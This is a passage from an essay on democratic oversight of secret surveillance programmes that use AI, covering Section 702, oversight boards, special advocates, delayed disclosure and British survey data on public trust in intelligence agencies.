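Access to an agency's secrets may not be enough when the agency relies on AI. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes a "double black box". The outer box is the traditional secrecy of national security, and the inner one is the AI, whose workings even its users may not understand (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025, *The Double Black Box*).

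A government lawyer reviewing a request to tap a suspect's phone can ask an analyst why they chose that suspect. But if a model gave the suspect a score of 0.87, the analyst may know no more than the lawyer about why. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, describes several such difficulties. Lawyers will struggle to trace the data that trained a model, particularly if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know how much autonomy a weapon had when it killed civilians, or whether officials used AI to write an intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

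Deeks wants Congress to restrict high-risk uses of AI and require reports on them, much as it requires reports on covert operations. Patel replies that such rules assume separate, identifiable actions, while an AI system may run continuously in the background, so Congress would have to define which of the system's decisions must be reported. Patel also doubts that legislators have the expertise to judge the reports, or much desire to restrain AI when both parties think it is essential for competing with China.

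AI could make some oversight easier, because an inspector can rerun the same model on 1,000 test cases and change one detail at a time, which nobody can do with an analyst's memory. But the agency or its supplier controls the model, data and computing power that the inspector needs.

### Following one rule through five steps

Suppose an assembly recommends "no bulk analysis of citizens' data without a warrant", and the legislature makes it law.

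| Step | What citizens would need to know | What they can usually find out |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Which powers and programmes exist, and how officials interpret the law | The text of the law |
| Informing the panel | How much the analysis helps and whom it harms | Past scandals, and successes that officials choose to reveal |
| Applying the rule | The facts of each case | Almost nothing |
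| Checking compliance | What the agency searched for, and in whose data | Yearly totals and some edited court opinions |
| Revising the rule | What the rule has prevented and what it has cost | When the law expires and how legislators vote |

Secrecy leaves framing fairly intact, because members can debate a power in general terms once they know it exists. The danger is secret definitions. The Patriot Act of 2001 let the American government demand records "relevant" to an investigation, and from 2006 a secret court accepted that this covered the phone records of nearly all Americans. Ron Wyden, a senator on the intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that people would be stunned to learn how the government interpreted the law, but he could not disclose the interpretation. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked the court's order, so an assembly debating the law in 2012 would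 not have known how the government was using it.

The imaginary rule has similar gaps. "Analysis" might include training a model on the data, and "citizens' data" might exclude records that the agency bought. An assembly could settle both points without seeing any secrets. It could also ask for a ban on secret interpretations that widen the agency's power. The United States partly addresses this problem by requiring the government to review important opinions of its surveillance court for possible release.

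Secrecy does much more damage when the panel tries to learn whether bulk analysis works. Lay people can follow technical evidence if the briefing is fair, but here almost everyone who knows the system works for the agency or its suppliers. Even researchers face the same difficulty. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) consulted 14 people for *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, all of whom were outside lawyers or came from government agencies or law enforcement. They wanted people with practical experience and acknowledge that this left less room for academics and others without it.

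Suppliers are not independent witnesses either, because they have contracts to protect. Deeks warns that they might misrepresent how well their systems work. Their knowledge may also be incomplete. Anthropic understood Claude but could not see how the Pentagon used it. Former officials know more, but many are still bound by secrecy. In South Korea, opponents of the reactors could fill their chapter of the briefing with published figures on cost and safety. Opponents of an intelligence system could describe the law and earlier abuses, but would have no figures to challenge the agency's.

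Suppose the agency says truthfully that bulk analysis helped in 40 investigations last year. The panel needs to know how many of those would have failed if the agency had needed a warrant, and only someone who can read the files can work that out. If 36 would have ended the same way, a warrant rule would cause four investigations a year to fail, not 40.

Judges and officials would apply the rule to individual cases even without secrecy, much as in Xiyue's division of labour, but secrecy stops the public from seeing what the rule means in practice. Suppose the agency runs a model over 10 million people's phone records, which no human reads. The model produces 50 names, and the agency applies for 50 warrants. It may argue that no "analysis" took place until an officer saw the names. If a judge accepts this, the rule loses most of its effect. Legislators can change the law the next month if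 the ruling is made in open court, but if the court sits in secret, nobody outside knows that the law needs changing.

Outsiders who want to check an agency's compliance have to rely on whatever the agency counts. An American law, Section 702, let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their messages with Americans. The FBI searched this material for information about particular Americans more than 57,000 times in 2023, 5,518 times in 2024 and 7,413 times in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). These totals don't show how many searches the FBI had good reason to make. The bureau has admitted to improper searches for people involved in the 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested at racial justice protests in 2020.

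AI could make reported search totals almost meaningless. The FBI might report a single search if it replaced its 7,413 searches with one standing instruction to a model to watch for the same people.

Legislators can revise the rule in public, and an expiry date forces them to consider doing so. In 2024 Congress extended Section 702 for two years, with some reforms but without the warrant requirement that privacy campaigners wanted for searches about Americans. The law lapsed in June 2026, and ABC News' *Clayton confirmation as DNI could pave way for extension* (2026) reports that senators let it lapse because of concerns about Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence. In November some leading Democrats were trying to renew it before the newly elected Congress took over. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) expected the new Democratic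 majority to reform the law. Privacy advocates told Sledge (2026) that early renewal would defy the midterm voters (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

The expiry date ensured that the law could not continue without a vote. But senators seem to have let the law lapse because of who was in charge, not because they had learned how well it worked. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) describes a debate over what a lapse would change. If terrorists struck during the lapse, officials could blame it, and the public could not check whether they were right.

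### Invented cases and vetted jurors

The easiest remedy is to give the panel realistic fictional cases. Janjeva and colleagues asked their participants to consider three invented scenarios and decide, as a practitioner would, whether an intrusion was necessary and proportionate. A lay panel could do the same with the 50 names above. It could say whether the first search needed a warrant, then reconsider the case with 5,000 names, or with a model that is usually wrong. Its answers would show officials what the members meant by "analysis" without the agency revealing anything.

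Scenarios partly make up for members' inability to see how a rule applies, but they can't show how well the real system works. Whoever writes them can bias the result. An agency would naturally write about a bomb plot that bulk analysis uncovers in time, and a campaigner about a journalist whose source loses her job. An overseer with access to the files could reduce this bias by choosing cases at random, including failures, and having someone disguise the details. So far the evidence for the method comes mainly from professionals, who already know what a typical case looks like.

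A bolder remedy is to let the panel see the secrets. Criminal courts provide a partial precedent. American jurors need no security clearance to see classified evidence, although the judge may let the government substitute a summary. British authorities may make extra checks on jurors in some national security trials. But a jury sees only the documents that bear on one defendant, while a panel deliberating on a surveillance system would need to see how the system performs across thousands of cases. Few agencies would show this to people they had not vetted.

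Vetting would change who takes part. Suppose that half of 100 volunteers trust the agency and half don't, and that vetting rejects or frightens off 10 per cent of those who trust it and 40 per cent of those who don't. That leaves 45 who trust the agency and 30 who don't, so 60 per cent of the pool now trusts it. A quota could restore the balance, but the remaining sceptics would all have passed vetting and let the state examine their debts, relationships and foreign relatives.

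Vetted jurors would be unable to explain their decision to the public. If they announced after four weekends that the benefits of bulk analysis outweighed its harms, for reasons they could not reveal, other citizens would have to take their word for it. This is an extreme form of what Lafont calls blind deference. Vetted jurors could make a better decision than uninformed ones and still have a weaker claim to speak for the public.

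### Bodies that may see the secrets

Democracies more often rely on cleared bodies, whose members can read classified files on the public's behalf. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office approves the most intrusive warrants, including those for bulk data, after considering whether they are necessary and proportionate. Its Technology Advisory Panel has studied how to measure intrusions on privacy. Together, the Office and the panel do much of the work of applying the rule and checking compliance that secrecy prevents the public from doing. They may also be able to see a little way into the inner black box, since the panel can ask engineers how a model works.

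Overseers still depend on what an agency tells them. In 2019 Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Adrian Fulford, found that MI5, the domestic security service, had handled intercepted data unlawfully, but he learned of the problem only when MI5 reported it. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the failings went back to late 2014, and that MI5 had not properly informed the ministers and judges who approved its warrants. The oversight system did expose the breach, but only after more than four years.

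Overseers may also come to see the world as the agencies do, a process known as capture. This can happen without corruption, because overseers hear from the same officials every week, seldom meet anyone the agencies have watched, and come from a small circle of experts. Janjeva and colleagues, for instance, had advised agencies and overseers through the technology panel, and the Turing Institute's defence and security programme supported their research. That experience makes their work better informed, but it also shows how few people are both knowledgeable and detached from the agencies.

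Parliamentary committees have a better democratic claim because voters elected their members, but the government usually keeps some control over what they publish. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister in October 2019, and the public could not read it until July 2020, seven months after a general election. A committee member may also learn something voters need to know and be forbidden to tell them, as Wyden's warning in 2011 shows.

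The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board shows that a body with security clearance can achieve a lot but can easily lose its independence. After the Snowden leaks, officials credited American surveillance with helping to stop more than 50 terrorist plots. The board examined the files on the collection of phone records. In January 2014 it reported that it had not found one case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A public panel could not have established this without access to the files. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year.

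The board should have five members from both parties. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. The Record reports that without a quorum of three the board could not open or close projects, though its staff could continue work it had already approved. In May 2025 a judge ruled that two of the firings were illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). But Williams was still the only member in April 2026, and that November James was still urging a court to protect the board (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

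Williams has said that the board remains "open for business" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*) and that it had lacked a quorum several times before. In April 2026, the board issued a staff report on Section 702 that praised the law's value and found that recent reforms had improved compliance. The report also warned that the FBI might miss threats because it was running fewer searches about Americans. In 2023, when all five seats were filled, a majority of the board recommended requiring court approval for such searches, and Williams dissented.

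Nextgov quotes critics who called the new document a "BethCLOB report" and said that a single member could not provide independent oversight. A spokesperson answered that the staff were working under rules the full board had adopted in 2024. The report may well be right that the FBI has become too hesitant, but readers can't check the files. They have to judge the conclusion partly by who reached it, and the president had decided who remained on the board.

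An oversight body with security clearance would protect the public better if the president or prime minister could not dismiss its members at will. An assembly could help by writing the questions that the body must answer in public each year. The questions might cover how many people's data the software examined for every warrant, how often a judge refused a request, and whether anyone had reinterpreted a word in the rule. The overseers would still be judges, lawyers and professors, but they would be investigating the questions of a more ordinary group.

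### A lawyer for the person outside the room

Closed courts can remedy one-sided expertise with special advocates, whom Britain has used since 1997 in cases, such as deportations, where the government relies on secret evidence. These lawyers have security clearance to see the evidence, and they challenge it in the interests of the person excluded from the hearing. After reading it, they usually can't discuss the case with that person without permission.

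The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court shows why it might help to have someone argue against the government. Between 1979 and 2012, the court normally heard only the government's side and refused 11 of about 33,900 applications. Judges also made officials change other requests, so the court was less compliant than that figure suggests. Since 2015, it has been able to call on outside lawyers when a case raises a new or significant question of law.

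A special advocate for the public could dispute the agency's claim that a model's first pass over 10 million records isn't "analysis", and could question the 40 successes before a summary went to an assembly. This would restore some of the argument that assembly members lose when every informed witness is on one side.

But an advocate can only test what the agency discloses, and needs a technical adviser who is both cleared and independent. The advocate also cannot ask the client for facts. A man whom the software links to a terrorist might be able to explain that they share a dentist, but nobody can tell him about the link. In 2011 a large group of Britain's special advocates told the government that closed hearings were inherently unfair, even with special advocates taking part. Being unable to consult a client matters less for a broad rule on bulk data, because the advocate represents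 everyone and no single client holds the missing explanation.

### Telling the public later

Delayed disclosure is the remedy closest to Thompson's temporary secrets. Patel points out that the public has learned from the surveillance court's partly blacked-out opinions how certain programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the rules. She infers that the government could reveal more about its AI than people commonly assume. Disclosure restores the most to deliberation at the revision step, because a new assembly can compare what officials promised with what happened.

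Chinen warns that governments may declassify documents decades too late to hold anyone accountable. Records about AI might be released sooner. If an agency replaces a model after 18 months, an enemy gains little from learning the old model's false-alarm rate two years later. Officials could reply that the new model may share the old one's weaknesses, so a judge might allow them to withhold particular details for longer. A fixed disclosure date with narrow exceptions would still be better than letting the agency choose the date.

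Late disclosure does not help someone who has already lost a job because of a false alert. A promise of disclosure can also lapse. Patel proposed publishing summaries of the yearly lists of high-impact AI systems that President Biden's 2024 memorandum required agencies to compile. That memorandum no longer applies, so an assembly should ask for a statute that requires disclosure.

### Trust without knowledge

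Some officials might answer that none of this is necessary because the public already trusts the agencies, and in Britain there is some evidence for that. *Trust without knowledge?* (Hiscoke, Ward and Lomas, 2025) reports a June 2023 YouGov survey of 2,068 people. Just under 60 per cent had high or moderate trust in the intelligence agencies, and only 6.4 per cent had none. By comparison, official statistics put trust in the national government at 27 per cent and in the police at 56 per cent.

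The same people knew little about the agencies. More than a quarter had never heard of GCHQ, which intercepts communications and would probably run much of the country's bulk analysis. Depending on the agency, only 10 to 13 per cent claimed to know its work in depth. When asked whether GCHQ had particular powers, often nearly half answered "don't know". Some 29 per cent believed that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, could lawfully break into private property in Britain, while 23 per cent said it could not. About a fifth got information about the agencies from films and television, compared with 8 per cent who used official sources.

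People who answered more questions correctly also tended to trust the agencies more. This is mildly encouraging for the agencies, but the survey cannot show that knowledge produces trust, because educated people may both know more and have more confidence in institutions. The questions also covered formal powers, and someone can know exactly what GCHQ is allowed to do without knowing how often its software is wrong.

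Apparent trust may also be resignation. Hiscoke and colleagues cite focus groups by Lina Dencik and Jonathan Cable, in which people seemed to accept surveillance because they felt powerless to stop it. *A Democratic Licence to Operate*, a British review that followed the Snowden leaks, reports that people expected the police to use bulk interception to find a missing person, but disliked the thought of their own data in official hands. The review compares this with accepting a website's terms and conditions without reading them.

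Consent of that kind has some value. More than half of the respondents thought that most of the agencies' work should stay secret but that the public should learn more in a few cases. People can reasonably hold this view about secrecy without knowing any secrets. It gives officials some support for keeping operations hidden while a cleared body watches them, but much less support for any particular power. A woman who trusts GCHQ but has never considered whether it should run a model over her phone records has neither agreed to that nor refused it.
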